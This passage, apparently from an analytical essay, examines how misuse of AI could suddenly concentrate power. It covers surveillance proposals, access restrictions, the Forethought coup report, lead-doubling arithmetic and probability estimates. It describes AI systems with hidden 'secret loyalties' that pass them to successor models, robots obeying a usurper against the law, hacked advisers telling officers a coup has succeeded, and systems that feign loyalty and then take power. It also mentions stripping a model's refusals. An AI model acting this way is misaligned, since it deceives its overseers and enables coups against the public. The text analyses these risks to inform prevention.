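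Bostrom supports a similar approach, called "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. He sees it as only part of an answer, because destruction may keep its advantage over protection even after every relevant technology exists. Some technologies are also hard to classify as dangerous or protective. A program that finds flaws in software helps companies repair them but also helps criminals exploit them, so its effect depends on who gets it first.

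### How long the defenders' head start lasts

Open-weight models limit the time defenders have to act first. Estimates of their lag behind the best closed models vary with the test, but in recent years most have ranged from a few months to about a year. Safeguards do little to extend that time. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt in which a few hundred dollars of further training made an open model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

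A head start of a few months could be ample against cyberattacks but nearly useless against a new disease. That may be long enough to fix important software, if its users install the fixes. The first widely used COVID-19 vaccines were authorised nearly a year after the virus's genome was published, and vaccinating the world took much longer. Improving the air in most public buildings would probably take decades.

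It also matters whether the attacker has to outperform the defenders or only has to be good enough. When the target is software, an attacker with last year's model faces defenders with this year's, and he may stay behind indefinitely. But if a model can help somebody make a recipe for ruin, it remains just as useful for that after better models exist. The attacker's lag then only delays the danger, and defenders have to find lasting protection before attackers get such a model.

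Even a model with no lag would not give everyone equal capability, because a person who downloads the best model in the world can run only as many copies as he can afford. This is a serious obstacle for a project that needs thousands of copies working for months, but not for one that needs a single competent adviser.

### What it would take to stop everyone

Punishment cannot deter someone who is willing to die, and censorship may not prevent another scientist from making the same discovery. If a technology let almost anyone cause devastation, the authorities would need to stop every attempt in advance. Bostrom calls the ability to do this "preventive policing".

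Bostrom imagines an extreme version, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send a continuous recording to AI systems, which alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. The officers can question the wearer, send a drone or make an arrest. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the world for less than 1% of world economic output.

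False alarms would be a problem even for a very accurate system. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million is about 8,000 people today. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, that would be eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for each real threat. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. To meet even that ratio, the system could wrongly flag no more than one person in 10,000.

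The policing would also have to cover every country, since one that refused could become a base for attacking all the others. Bostrom therefore says that strong global governance would be needed too, and that a single dominant superpower might in principle provide it. Those who ran such a system would have extraordinary power. Bostrom acknowledges that the system could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, "it could be game over for political progress".

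Bostrom is more cautious than Cremer and Kemp's reading of his paper suggests. He says the hypothesis gives a reason to develop these powers, but explicitly leaves open whether that reason outweighs the objections. He does argue that waiting may be unwise, because a surveillance system might take years to build, while a dangerous discovery could spread in days. He raises the possibility of building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, which he admits could amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". He also suggests a careful system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a panic.

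Martin's scenario "Freedom in Security" describes how such a system could expand beyond its purpose through mission creep. In 2035, after several disasters and near misses with AI, Western countries replace NATO with an alliance meant to protect them from rogue systems and terrorists. More attacks lead them to adopt a "temporary" surveillance state. The alliance then turns its tools for countering foreign propaganda on its own population, and the tools distort its leaders' judgement as well. The emergency powers become permanent, creating a tyranny that nobody intended.

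Martin gives this scenario 3 out of 10 for plausibility and 4 out of 10 for the chance of existential catastrophe, both lower than his scores for the Visigoths. Courts, interest groups and public opinion would resist it, and he thinks a more limited expansion of police powers is much more likely. He says some of that expansion might be necessary, and that outsiders might find it extremely hard to tell when it had gone too far.

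An essay in Breakthrough Journal that is sceptical of talk about AI and extinction suggests that the choice may be less stark. It argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the necessary measures are less sweeping than either alarmists or their critics suppose. For biology, Bostrom himself lists several narrower measures, including background checks for staff in certain laboratories and having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order. These would affect far fewer people than universal surveillance. He warns that they would protect against only some of the possible dangers, but since nobody has found a technology that would require universal surveillance, they seem the better place to start.

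### Restricting access or spreading it

Restricting access to AI is less intrusive than watching everyone, and companies already do it. In September 2026, OpenAI limited the strongest cyber features of its GPT-6 Astra model to selected users. Such a restriction is meant to keep defenders ahead by giving security experts an ability before criminals have it.

The case for restriction is strongest when an ability is much more useful for attack than for defence, or when defenders need only a short time to prepare. Restriction is also easier to reverse than release, because a company can offer a feature to more people later but cannot recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it. If a single successful attack could be catastrophic, it is not enough for nearly all users to behave well.

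Those who favour wide access can reply that there are many defenders too. A small hospital, or an unpaid programmer who maintains widely used software, may need the best tools as much as a large security company does, but is less likely to be selected for access. Independent researchers also need access to find faults that a developer has missed or would rather not discuss. If criminals can steal a model or download an equivalent a few months later, a long restriction may mostly hold back people who obey it.

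Wide access to AI also provides some protection against the people who would keep their access under a restriction. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI might use it to plan how to seize power or to take control of military systems. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a government might restrict powerful AI to a trusted few. Such a restriction could create a group of this kind.

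In the toy model, if 1,000 actors hold equal shares of capability and one turns malicious, that actor needs an offence advantage of about 100 to overcome the others when they spend 10% of their capability on defence. If a restriction leaves only 20 actors with equal shares, a malicious one needs an advantage of only 1.9. The restriction therefore reduces both the number of actors who might turn malicious and the advantage each would need by a factor of about 50. Careful selection may make the 20 more trustworthy than the 1,000, though people who want power have a strong reason to get themselves selected.

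However, restricting one dangerous feature need not concentrate control of AI in general. A company could limit a tool that breaks into computer networks while still letting the public use the same model for medicine, programming or checking what their government is doing. That would remove little of the capability that ordinary people could use to defend themselves. Keeping an entire frontier model secret would remove much more, and Forethought's warning is mainly about this kind of exclusive control.

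It also matters who controls the restricted system. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" for surveillance, in which several independent parties must agree before anyone can use the system, and each sees only the information it needs. A similar rule could apply to powerful AI, with outside auditors, courts or rival institutions able to block its use. This would keep an ability from millions of people without trusting one person with it, but it would not help if the parties conspired, and it might slow the response to a real attack.

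## How misuse could concentrate power suddenly

Someone who controlled the world's strongest AI would have a great advantage over everyone else, but would not yet rule anybody. Premise (3b), that misuse of AI could suddenly concentrate power in very few hands, requires a way to turn that advantage into rule before other people can stop it.

### What counts as power

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others", an idea they borrow from the sociologist Max Weber. The words about resistance exclude much of what people loosely call influence. In this sense, a mayor shows far more power by building a motorway against the town's united opposition than by building a park that the whole town wants.

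Power is concentrated when a very small group can get its way even if everyone else resists. Stead and Hobbs call the concentration extreme when AI helps one or a few actors gain power, those actors use it to severely disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Premise (5) covers entrenchment, so (3b) requires only the first two conditions.

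Nobody has that much power today. No company earns as much as 1% of the world's output, and no government makes all the important decisions, although Rose Hadshar notes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people choosing careers, that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Somebody who seized one country would still face the others, though they might not be able to resist for long if that country had by far the best AI.

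### What rulers have needed from other people

Even a tyrant cannot police a country alone. Dean Ball, who runs OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, starts from this point in the essay that launched the team's blog, AI Futures, in September 2026. He writes that the views are his own and not the company's. Rulers have kept their monopoly on force by relying on soldiers and police, the officials who organised them, and the taxpayers who paid for them. These people had to cooperate, or at least not refuse in large numbers. Ball cites David Hume's remark that rulers have nothing but opinion to support them.

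AI could remove each of these needs. Autonomous weapons could do the work of soldiers, software could do most of the work of officials, and a state could draw its revenue from data centres instead of wages. Ball concludes that power might then no longer depend on a bargain with society. People could keep electing representatives after losing the means to make a government listen.

There is some evidence about what happens when governments don't depend on taxpayers, because a few already live off other income. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups cites research on the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live on income from natural resources to be less accountable. Norway is an exception, since it was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But every ruler so far, even in the richest oil monarchies, has still needed soldiers and officials.

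### Whom the AI obeys

In their April 2025 Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group might exploit this change. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills a coup requires, such as strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking.

Such AI would also be plentiful. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have computers that perform 10²³ operations a second. Estimates of the human brain's equivalent range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used its computers as efficiently as a brain, the number of copies the company could run at human speed would lie between

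10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10 billion.

This range is too wide to be a useful forecast. But even the lowest figure is two-thirds of the 1.5 million people that 80,000 Hours says it takes to run Amazon, and the AI workers would never sleep, resign or contact the press.

It also matters whose orders the copies follow. An AI workforce is singularly loyal if it openly obeys one person or a small group. Forethought does not expect this by default, because lawmakers and the public will press for systems that obey the law. But even a leader who isn't considering a coup has good reasons to want loyal systems, and leaders often have a legitimate claim to give orders. In one of the report's examples, an army hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis. Its engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. When the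 two conflict, some robots follow the head of state.

Deciding in advance which orders a military robot should refuse is hard. In a constitutional crisis, authorities disagree about what the law is, and a robot may have less information about recent events than a human officer would. Refusing every doubtful order would make it useless to an army, but if it accepted every plausible justification, a usurper could use it to seize power.

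A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. The system would do its official job well but further that person or group's interests when it mattered. At the time of the report, researchers had trained models to conceal an aim, but the deception was basic and easy to detect. Training a company's main product to do this would have taken a lot of technical work, which colleagues might have noticed. Forethought fears that more capable AI will hide its aims better, and that a company whose AI does its research will have few employees who could notice the work. A compromised system that helped design its successors could also pass the loyalty on to them.

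Detection may improve too. The report cites an experiment in which teams of auditors looked for an aim that other researchers had hidden in a model. Teams with access to the model's training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. So a hidden loyalty seems most likely to go undetected where outsiders have little access to the model, or have much weaker AI than the company they are inspecting.

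One company could gain exclusive access to the strongest AI capabilities, or a few people within a company could. Davidson and his colleagues expect rising costs to drive some developers out, and they worry that a government might merge the rest into a single national project. Within a project, managers might keep their own access to dangerous capabilities while denying it to most staff, and researchers replaced by AI would no longer need access. The number of groups training the most expensive models has grown, from four between 2000 and 2020 to more than twenty since then. Davidson and his colleagues acknowledge this evidence against concentration but still think the pressures towards it are stronger.

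Each kind of control makes the others easier to get. A chief executive whose AI researchers openly obey him can order them to build secret loyalties into the next model. Someone with exclusive access to the best hacking and research systems can build them in without outsiders detecting it. A secretly loyal system can do its best work only for the person it secretly serves, which gives him exclusive access to its full abilities even when others appear to be using the same product.

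Forethought illustrates the combination with a fictional Dr Reeves, whom the American government puts in charge of a single national AI project in 2030. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Later, afraid of what the Pentagon will do with his work, he makes all future systems secretly loyal to him, including those that end up in drones and tanks. When the president seems about to escalate a conflict, robots surround the White House.

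Reeves did not start out wanting to rule. According to the report, the most plausible usurper at first seeks only moderate power, which makes the motive in premise (2) more common than it sounds and harder to screen for.

### From obedient machines to a coup

The report describes three ways someone could turn autonomous weapons against the state if armed forces come to rely on them. A leader could command the weapons openly because their designers gave his orders too much weight. The weapons could be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. Or an attacker with far better cyber capabilities could break into many of them at once, disabling some and using the rest. This last danger is greatest if one company's AI designed most of the weapons, because they might then share flaws.

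In a fourth method, a company or an official with exclusive access to advanced AI could design and build weapons privately. This does not require the army to have automated. Raising a private army now takes many people and a long time, and somebody would notice. If robots did both the design and the manufacturing, the build-up might be quick and secret enough to succeed.

None of these methods necessarily requires control of the whole army. The report gives examples of coups by tiny forces, including one in 1967 in which 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin). Such coups work when the rest of the army stays in its barracks, often because each unit believes the others have already accepted the result.

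AI could also help with a traditional coup. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, though very few in mature democracies. Forethought imagines officers who all rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it so that it tells every officer at the same moment that the coup has wide support and has already succeeded.

An elected leader could also remove the checks on his power one at a time. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader selectively enforce minor laws against his opponents. AI systems built to obey him could replace civil servants who might refuse or leak an order, even in bodies such as electoral commissions that exist to restrain him. Leaders in Hungary, Poland and Venezuela weakened such checks without advanced AI. This path therefore requires the smallest advance in technology,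 but it would usually take years, and voters have sometimes reversed it.

### Wealth and information

Hadshar's guide for 80,000 Hours includes these seizures of power and adds economic and epistemic routes to power. Epistemic routes interfere with what people know and how well they can act on it together.

One company or country might take an economic route to power, becoming so rich that existing institutions no longer constrain it. In the extreme case, it would outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a country begins with a quarter of world output and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. It would reach 99% of world output in about 25 years, or about nine if its economy doubled every year. Rivals could use those years to copy its technology, tax its trade or form an alliance against it, so this route is sudden only if AI makes growth far faster than anything on record. An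 early lead in space could have a similar effect if the first to arrive could claim resources there and defend them. Hadshar considers all these possibilities speculative.

The epistemic route matters mainly because it weakens resistance to the others. Companies can keep their progress secret, and events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People may come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that made them. Those with the best systems could also lobby every legislator with arguments and offers designed for that person. Nobody knows how well this would work, and Hadshar doubts that this kind of interference alone would concentrate power to an extreme degree.

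In her fictional example, a company called Apex AI gains seats on a government council that controls American AI, and also supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2035 its executives could seize the council outright, but they don't need to, because the advisers draft the proposals, evaluate the options and filter the news, and every important decision favors Apex. No single event is a coup, and most of the public never learns that anything has happened.

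### Why it could happen quickly

Leading AI companies have often been only months apart. How much a few months are worth depends on how fast AI is improving. If a rival follows the same path as the leader *L* months later, and capability doubles every *d* months, the leader's capability divided by the rival's is

2^(L/d).

If capability doubles every four months, a leader with a four-month lead is twice as capable as its nearest rival. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 16 times as capable.

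| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 12 months | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

A doubling time of four months is realistic on at least one measure. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks AI systems complete 80% of the time was doubling about every four months. The doubling time could shorten if AI takes over AI research, because better systems would then build better systems. The first company to reach this point would speed up before its rivals did.

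Suppose full automation of research cuts the doubling time from four months to one, and the nearest rival is four months behind. On the day the leader automates its research, it is twice as capable as the rival. Four months later, when the rival automates too, the leader is 16 times as capable. At the old rate, the leader would have needed a year to widen its lead that much, even if the rival had made no progress at all.

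The gap could also close quickly. If easy improvements run out after four months of rapid growth, the leader slows down while the rival goes through the same burst. After another four months, the leader is again only twice as capable as its rival. It would have been more than eight times as capable for less than three months in total, a short time in which to take over a country.

The Forethought report cites Davidson's guess that there is a 40% chance that software improvements alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If capability had been doubling every four months, that would mean nine doublings, and the leader would be 512 times as capable as a rival four months behind.

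Research involves more than thinking, which limits how much AI could speed it up. If researchers now spend half their time waiting for computer experiments, and AI cannot shorten that wait, even instantaneous thinking would only double the speed of the work. The doubling time would fall from four months to two, and a four-month lead would give a ratio of four. For the doubling time to fall to one month, waiting for experiments could take up no more than a quarter of researchers' time now. Cleverer researchers might need fewer experiments, but nobody knows how many fewer.

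### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI is doing more of the research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still chose the priorities, and according to Help Net Security, they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

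Independent evidence is less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that judging what counts as a good answer may be harder to automate than programming.

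AI developers can also automate a lot of research without getting results any sooner. An index of model capabilities kept by the research group Epoch AI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the newest models roughly fit that trend. If AI were already making AI research much faster, we would expect the index to be rising faster than before. It may yet do so, or AI's help may have kept progress steady while the problems got harder. For now, there is good evidence that AI is automating research, but not that this has led to a runaway acceleration.

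### What the ratio leaves out

Even a ratio of 16 is weak evidence about who would win a struggle for power. If capability means the length of task a system can complete, the leader's AI can do a job that would take a person 16 days, while its rival's can only do a one-day job. That advantage is very useful, but it doesn't let the company's chief executive collect taxes or command soldiers. The police can still enter the company's data centres, and the electricity company can cut off their power.

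Someone using AI to seize power would need money, and might well get it. Forethought estimates that employers spend about $50 trillion a year on human labour, so AI that could replace most workers might earn trillions. Customers take time to adopt new systems, but investors might pay in advance.

He would also need hardware, which comes from very few suppliers. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. These bottlenecks would help him if he already controlled one, but they would also give everyone else a way to stop him.

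A usurper would also need weapons, which he would have to build, hack or command. Finally, he would need legitimacy, or enough force to do without it. Even if his robots held the presidential palace, he would still have to get provincial governors, banks and foreign governments to treat him as the ruler. An elected leader begins with legitimacy and an army but may lack the best AI, while the head of an AI company is in the opposite position.

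### What might stop a sudden seizure

Physical limits are most serious for someone who starts without an army. A superhuman engineer can design a drone in an afternoon, but manufacturing it takes a factory with machine tools, metal, electricity and deliveries, which people would notice. Forethought replies that an AI company might legally build a huge industrial base and convert it to military use only when the government tried to break the company up. That is possible, but the years of building would give the government repeated chances to act. Someone who commands or hacks an existing robot army avoids these limits because the state has already built it. The danger from using such an army therefore depends on how far armies automate, which other people can observe and limit.

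Competition from rivals close behind would also reduce the danger. Even if capability doubled every month, a company with a one-month lead would be at most twice as capable as its nearest rival. But to stop a coup, a rival would have to learn of the plan in time and make its systems available to the courts, the legislature or loyal parts of the army. If those institutions have no strong AI of their own and no agreement with anyone who does, the relevant gap is the one between them and the usurper, which could be several years even when the nearest competitor is a month behind.

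The oldest protection against a sudden seizure of power is that people can refuse to carry out orders. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor who was investigating him, and the attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than comply. The next official in line carried out the order, but the public outcry helped end Nixon's presidency ten months later. A refusal can matter even when it doesn't stop the order, because other people learn from it what is going on.

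Automation weakens this protection by reducing the number of people who need to know. Suppose a plot requires 100 people, each with a 2% chance of giving it away. Its chance of staying secret is only 13%. If AI systems replace 95 of them and don't give the plot away, that chance rises to about 90%.

The machines might refuse instead. Forethought recommends training them to follow the law and to reject attempts to create secret loyalties, and ensuring that no single person can direct enough military systems to stage a coup. Among a thousand soldiers, a few will probably object whatever their training, but copies of one system tend to make the same choice, so a thousand robots running it may all object or all obey. Replacing soldiers with robots would therefore protect a country better if the designers chose well, but would remove the protection of soldiers' consciences entirely if they chose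 badly.

People will also have to build and approve these systems before the systems can replace anybody, and refusing at that stage could do the most good. Some may not realise what they are helping to build, however, and others may see the danger but think a foreign enemy is worse.

A usurper also has reason to hesitate because the AI might not really be loyal to him. Forethought notes that someone could stage a successful coup with systems that only pretended to be loyal, then lose power to them. An ambitious person who takes misalignment seriously might decide the risk is too great.

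### Losing power without a coup

Most people could lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because they depend on people. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is around 70% of output. If AI did nearly all the work, both kinds of influence would weaken.

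Competition pushes firms to hand more decisions to AI, because those that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't. As the successful firms grow richer, they press governments and the public for rules that suit them, and states that get their revenue from taxing AI have less reason to care what citizens want. Anyone who resists these pressures is eventually replaced by someone who doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people stay comfortable but no longer direct the economy, from a severe one, in which people cannot afford land, energy or food. They regard permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe in either case.

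Nobody intends the harm in Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual loss of control, so it is not misuse, and a law against coups would not prevent it. They think much of the power may pass to AI systems rather than to a few people, in which case the systems' owners would lose power along with everyone else. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also separates it from misuse, classing it as unintentional and as the work of many agents.

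Small misuses can also add up. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative version, many lesser disruptions weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Her example is set in 2040 and involves many malicious people, none of whom intends the collapse. Fake images and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, criminals attack power grids through household devices, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

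Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, develops a similar idea for a world where no single actor dominates. Disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and concentrated wealth might together do far more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. He claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately leaves aside how AI might strengthen defences.

That omission is close to the main complaint that *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes about both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. In their accounts, each harm contributes to the next, but hardly anything counteracts these harms. People in real societies strike, vote, pass laws and riot, and how they react depends on what they believe is happening as well as what is actually happening. A slow decline gives them years to react. On this view, it would be surprising if people lost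 their livelihoods and their say in government without a major conflict.

The criticism has less force against a sudden seizure, which leaves little time to organise. But the slow process can make a sudden seizure easier. As AI replaces soldiers and officials for ordinary commercial or military reasons, a future usurper would need fewer people to agree. A coup that is impossible while armies consist of people could become possible without anyone having planned for that.

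Jedlička also argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could disrupt society before the AI exists. Hadshar sees a similar danger in publicity about power grabs. If a president believes that an AI company is preparing to seize the state, he may take control of the company first. If its executives expect him to do so, they have a reason to act before he does. Each side could sincerely regard its seizure of power as self-defence.

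## Who could seize control

Premise (3b) covers anyone who might seize power with AI. A teenager with a downloaded model and the president of the United States are both individuals, but they start from such different positions that evidence about one hardly applies to the other. The table compares four kinds of actor.

| Actor | Already holds | Lacks | Must get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private person with a public model | A capable model and some savings | Hardware, weapons, authority | Cloud companies, police, armies, everyone with better AI |
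| Thief of model weights | A copy of a leading model | Hardware to run many copies, and the next model | The developer's security, then all of the above |
| Insider or leader at an AI company | The best models; a leader also has hardware, money and staff | An army and legal authority | Colleagues, the board, the company's own government, other states |
| Head of government | Army, police, taxes, legal authority | Often the best AI | Courts, the legislature, generals and officials, other states |

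### A private person with a public model

An individual can download a capable model and train away its refusals, but still needs computers to run it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar argues that AI will make it much easier to turn money into labour. A billionaire today can't simply buy ten million employees, because people have particular skills, refuse some kinds of work and become harder to organise as their numbers grow. These limits mostly wouldn't apply to AI workers, and anyone with enough computing power could immediately create more. This helps billionaires, companies and governments much more than someone with ordinary savings.

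If each copy of an AI worker cost a dollar an hour to run (an invented figure), a million dollars would pay for 1,000 copies for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The head of a company running a million copies, the lowest of Forethought's estimates for 2030, would spend a million dollars every hour.

A private individual also has the same model as everyone else. Hadshar worries about concentrated power because she expects small groups to have far more AI, and better AI, than other people. She points out that there would be little reason to worry if AI made everyone more capable.

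An individual trying to seize control with AI would struggle to build up hardware secretly, because a large cluster of chips needs a building, a supplier and a great deal of electricity. If he rents computers instead, the cloud company can close his account. Hacked computers cost nothing, but their owners may notice, and machines scattered across the internet work together slowly. So he probably couldn't hide enough computing power to conquer a country, unless something else changes.

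An individual might have the AI earn the money. If he started with $10,000 and doubled it every month, he would have more than $10 billion after 20 months. But millions of competitors could run the same model and try the same schemes, and a fortune that size is hard to hide from banks and tax authorities.

An individual with a million dollars could also discover how to get the same work from AI with a thousandth of the computing power. His money would then go as far as a billion dollars would without the discovery. But AI companies have far more researchers looking for such methods, so he is unlikely to find one first or to keep it to himself for long.

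The change that would most plausibly let an individual seize control is one made by governments. If a country had already automated its army, someone might be able to hack its weapons, but would have to keep control of them while their operators tried to switch them off.

Without such a change, a lone malicious person is mainly a risk through destruction rather than through seizing control. He can release a pathogen that keeps spreading after he dies, but a ruler has to stay alive, make himself known and get people or machines to obey him for years. Dean Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* mentions malicious individuals who can easily harm millions alongside companies that dominate everyone, but being able to harm millions of people is not enough to rule them.

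### A thief of model weights

A model's parameters, or weights, are data, so a thief can copy them without removing the original. Someone who stole the weights of an unreleased model would get the results of years of research and could remove its safeguards.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes the view of Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, that security at the leading AI companies is not strong enough. Christiano thinks that if a company built a very powerful system and then delayed using it for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system and the techniques used to build it would leak or be stolen.

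Delay increases the risk of theft because a thief needs to succeed only once. If the chance of a successful theft were 2% a month (again an invented figure), the chance over a year would be about 22%. A company that paused for a year to make its system safe would therefore face a considerable risk that somebody less careful would run the system first.

A thief would still need computers to run the stolen weights. A private thief could run a few copies, sell the weights or publish them, and publication would spread the capability to everyone with suitable hardware. A state with large data centres could make much more use of the weights. Christiano and Patel discuss theft by China, which is more worrying than theft by a lone hacker.

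Theft can also undo a concentration of power. If the leading company's nearest rival steals its model weights, the rival immediately has an equally capable model. The leading company's chief executive is then less able to seize power, although the rival may be more able to. But the rival soon falls behind again if it cannot improve the stolen model.

### An insider or leader at an AI company

An employee who already has the right access could copy a model's weights or try to give the model a secret loyalty. His main obstacle would be colleagues who might notice. A chief executive can order the work done, and has hardware, money and a plausible business reason for asking.

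Stead and Hobbs observe that company leaders have needed the support of their boards and senior executives, and that AI could weaken this check on their power, as it could for heads of state.

The company's own government is a harder obstacle. Gautam Mukunda compares today's AI companies to the British East India Company, which ruled an empire (*AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bulgarian account of his Bloomberg column). It minted coins, collected taxes and ran courts. Its army of about 260,000 was roughly twice the size of Britain's, and the soldiers swore loyalty to the company instead of the Crown. But after the Indian uprising of 1857, Britain nationalised the company and took over its land and army.

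A government can stop even a company with a larger army than its own, but it may act slowly. The East India Company won the right to tax Bengal in 1765 and raised taxes during a famine that killed at least a million people. In the 1770s, nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned its shares or received payments from it. The company was also ruling people thousands of miles from London, whereas the head of an AI company who tried to seize his own country would threaten the politicians best placed to stop him.

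He might avoid that confrontation by gaining influence over the politicians first. In one of Hadshar's scenarios, American political parties use AI to help choose their candidates, and the technology companies that run the systems have biased those systems, so the successful candidates are those who approve of what the companies are doing. Most voters no longer have jobs and support whoever offers the best handouts, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Elections continue, but the government already does what the oligarchs want, so nobody has to defeat it.

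### A head of government

A head of government already has most of what the others lack. He may not have the best AI, but he might be able to seize it. Stead and Hobbs include policy, force and coercion among the ways control of AI systems can suddenly change hands. For example, a president might use emergency powers to take over a data centre, while the company that owned it would have no comparable way to take over the army.

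Someone trying to seize power in a democracy would have to get past courts, legislators and officials who could refuse his orders. An autocrat has usually overcome these checks already, so his main obstacle to ruling the world is other countries. That obstacle is large because, as 80,000 Hours notes, no country accounts for more than a quarter of world output.

An autocrat could use AI to strengthen his position at home before he tried anything abroad. In GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?*, the former White House AI adviser Ben Buchanan warns that autocracies could use it to intensify surveillance, censorship and crackdowns. But he adds that China may be dangerously overconfident about its ability to control the technology.

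Autocrats also tend to be badly informed. *Trump could learn a few lessons from President Xi* (2026), a column in the Los Angeles Times, draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese officials withhold bad news from Xi Jinping and sometimes invent good news. According to the report, the government increasingly can't make important personnel decisions or conduct basic diplomacy without explicit direction from the top. Such a ruler could easily misjudge how good his country's AI is. AI advisers might tell him the truth, unless their developers feared him as much as his officials do.

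### What one forecaster expects

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives probability estimates for these routes. Forethought's newsletter published the estimates in November 2026, and nonplus posted them under that name on the discussion site LessWrong. The overall estimate is about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

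Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI (A1) and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company (D2). A company leader's main obstacle is his own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and can stop it, so nonplus puts the routes for company leaders at only about 8% in total.

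The D2 route removes that obstacle. The company supplies the AI, and the head of government supplies the army, the legal powers and an assurance that the government will not intervene. Courts and legislators might still resist, but the organisation most able to stop the company would be working with it.

Private individuals and thieves appear to account for very little of the 23%. One group of routes makes up more than half of it, or at least 11.5 percentage points, and company leaders add about 8. If the two groups don't overlap, less than four points are left for everyone else.

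The 23% figure combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges. Breaking a question into parts can expose inconsistencies, but the estimates for the parts are still guesses. If a route requires three successive steps, each with a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all three is 12.5%. If each guess is 60% instead, the result is 21.6%, though hardly anybody could distinguish 50% from 60% on a question like this.

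The estimate also leaves out the chance that its two conditions hold. Suppose there is a 70% chance of superintelligence this century and, if it arrives, a 50% chance that people can make it do what they intend. The unconditional risk from these futures is then

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.23 ≈ 8%,

of which company leaders account for about 2.8 percentage points. If the chance of solving alignment were only 10%, the total would fall to 1.6%, because a usurper needs AI that obeys him. This isn't a reason to hope that alignment fails, since an AI system might then take power itself. The calculation also leaves out people who seize power with AI short of superintelligence, or with systems that obey them only some of the time.

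Even an 8% risk would be enormous, but that figure is not quite the probability of an existential catastrophe. Controlling "the future" presumably requires lasting control, so the estimate seems to cover premise (5). It doesn't cover premise (6), because a small group could control the future and govern it well.

### A more sceptical rating

Martin rates totalitarian takeover as low in plausibility and moderate to high in severity. He considers war a bigger threat, with moderate plausibility and high severity. He thinks "decay", in which AI makes civilisation more fragile, is more plausible than either but less likely to end in existential catastrophe.

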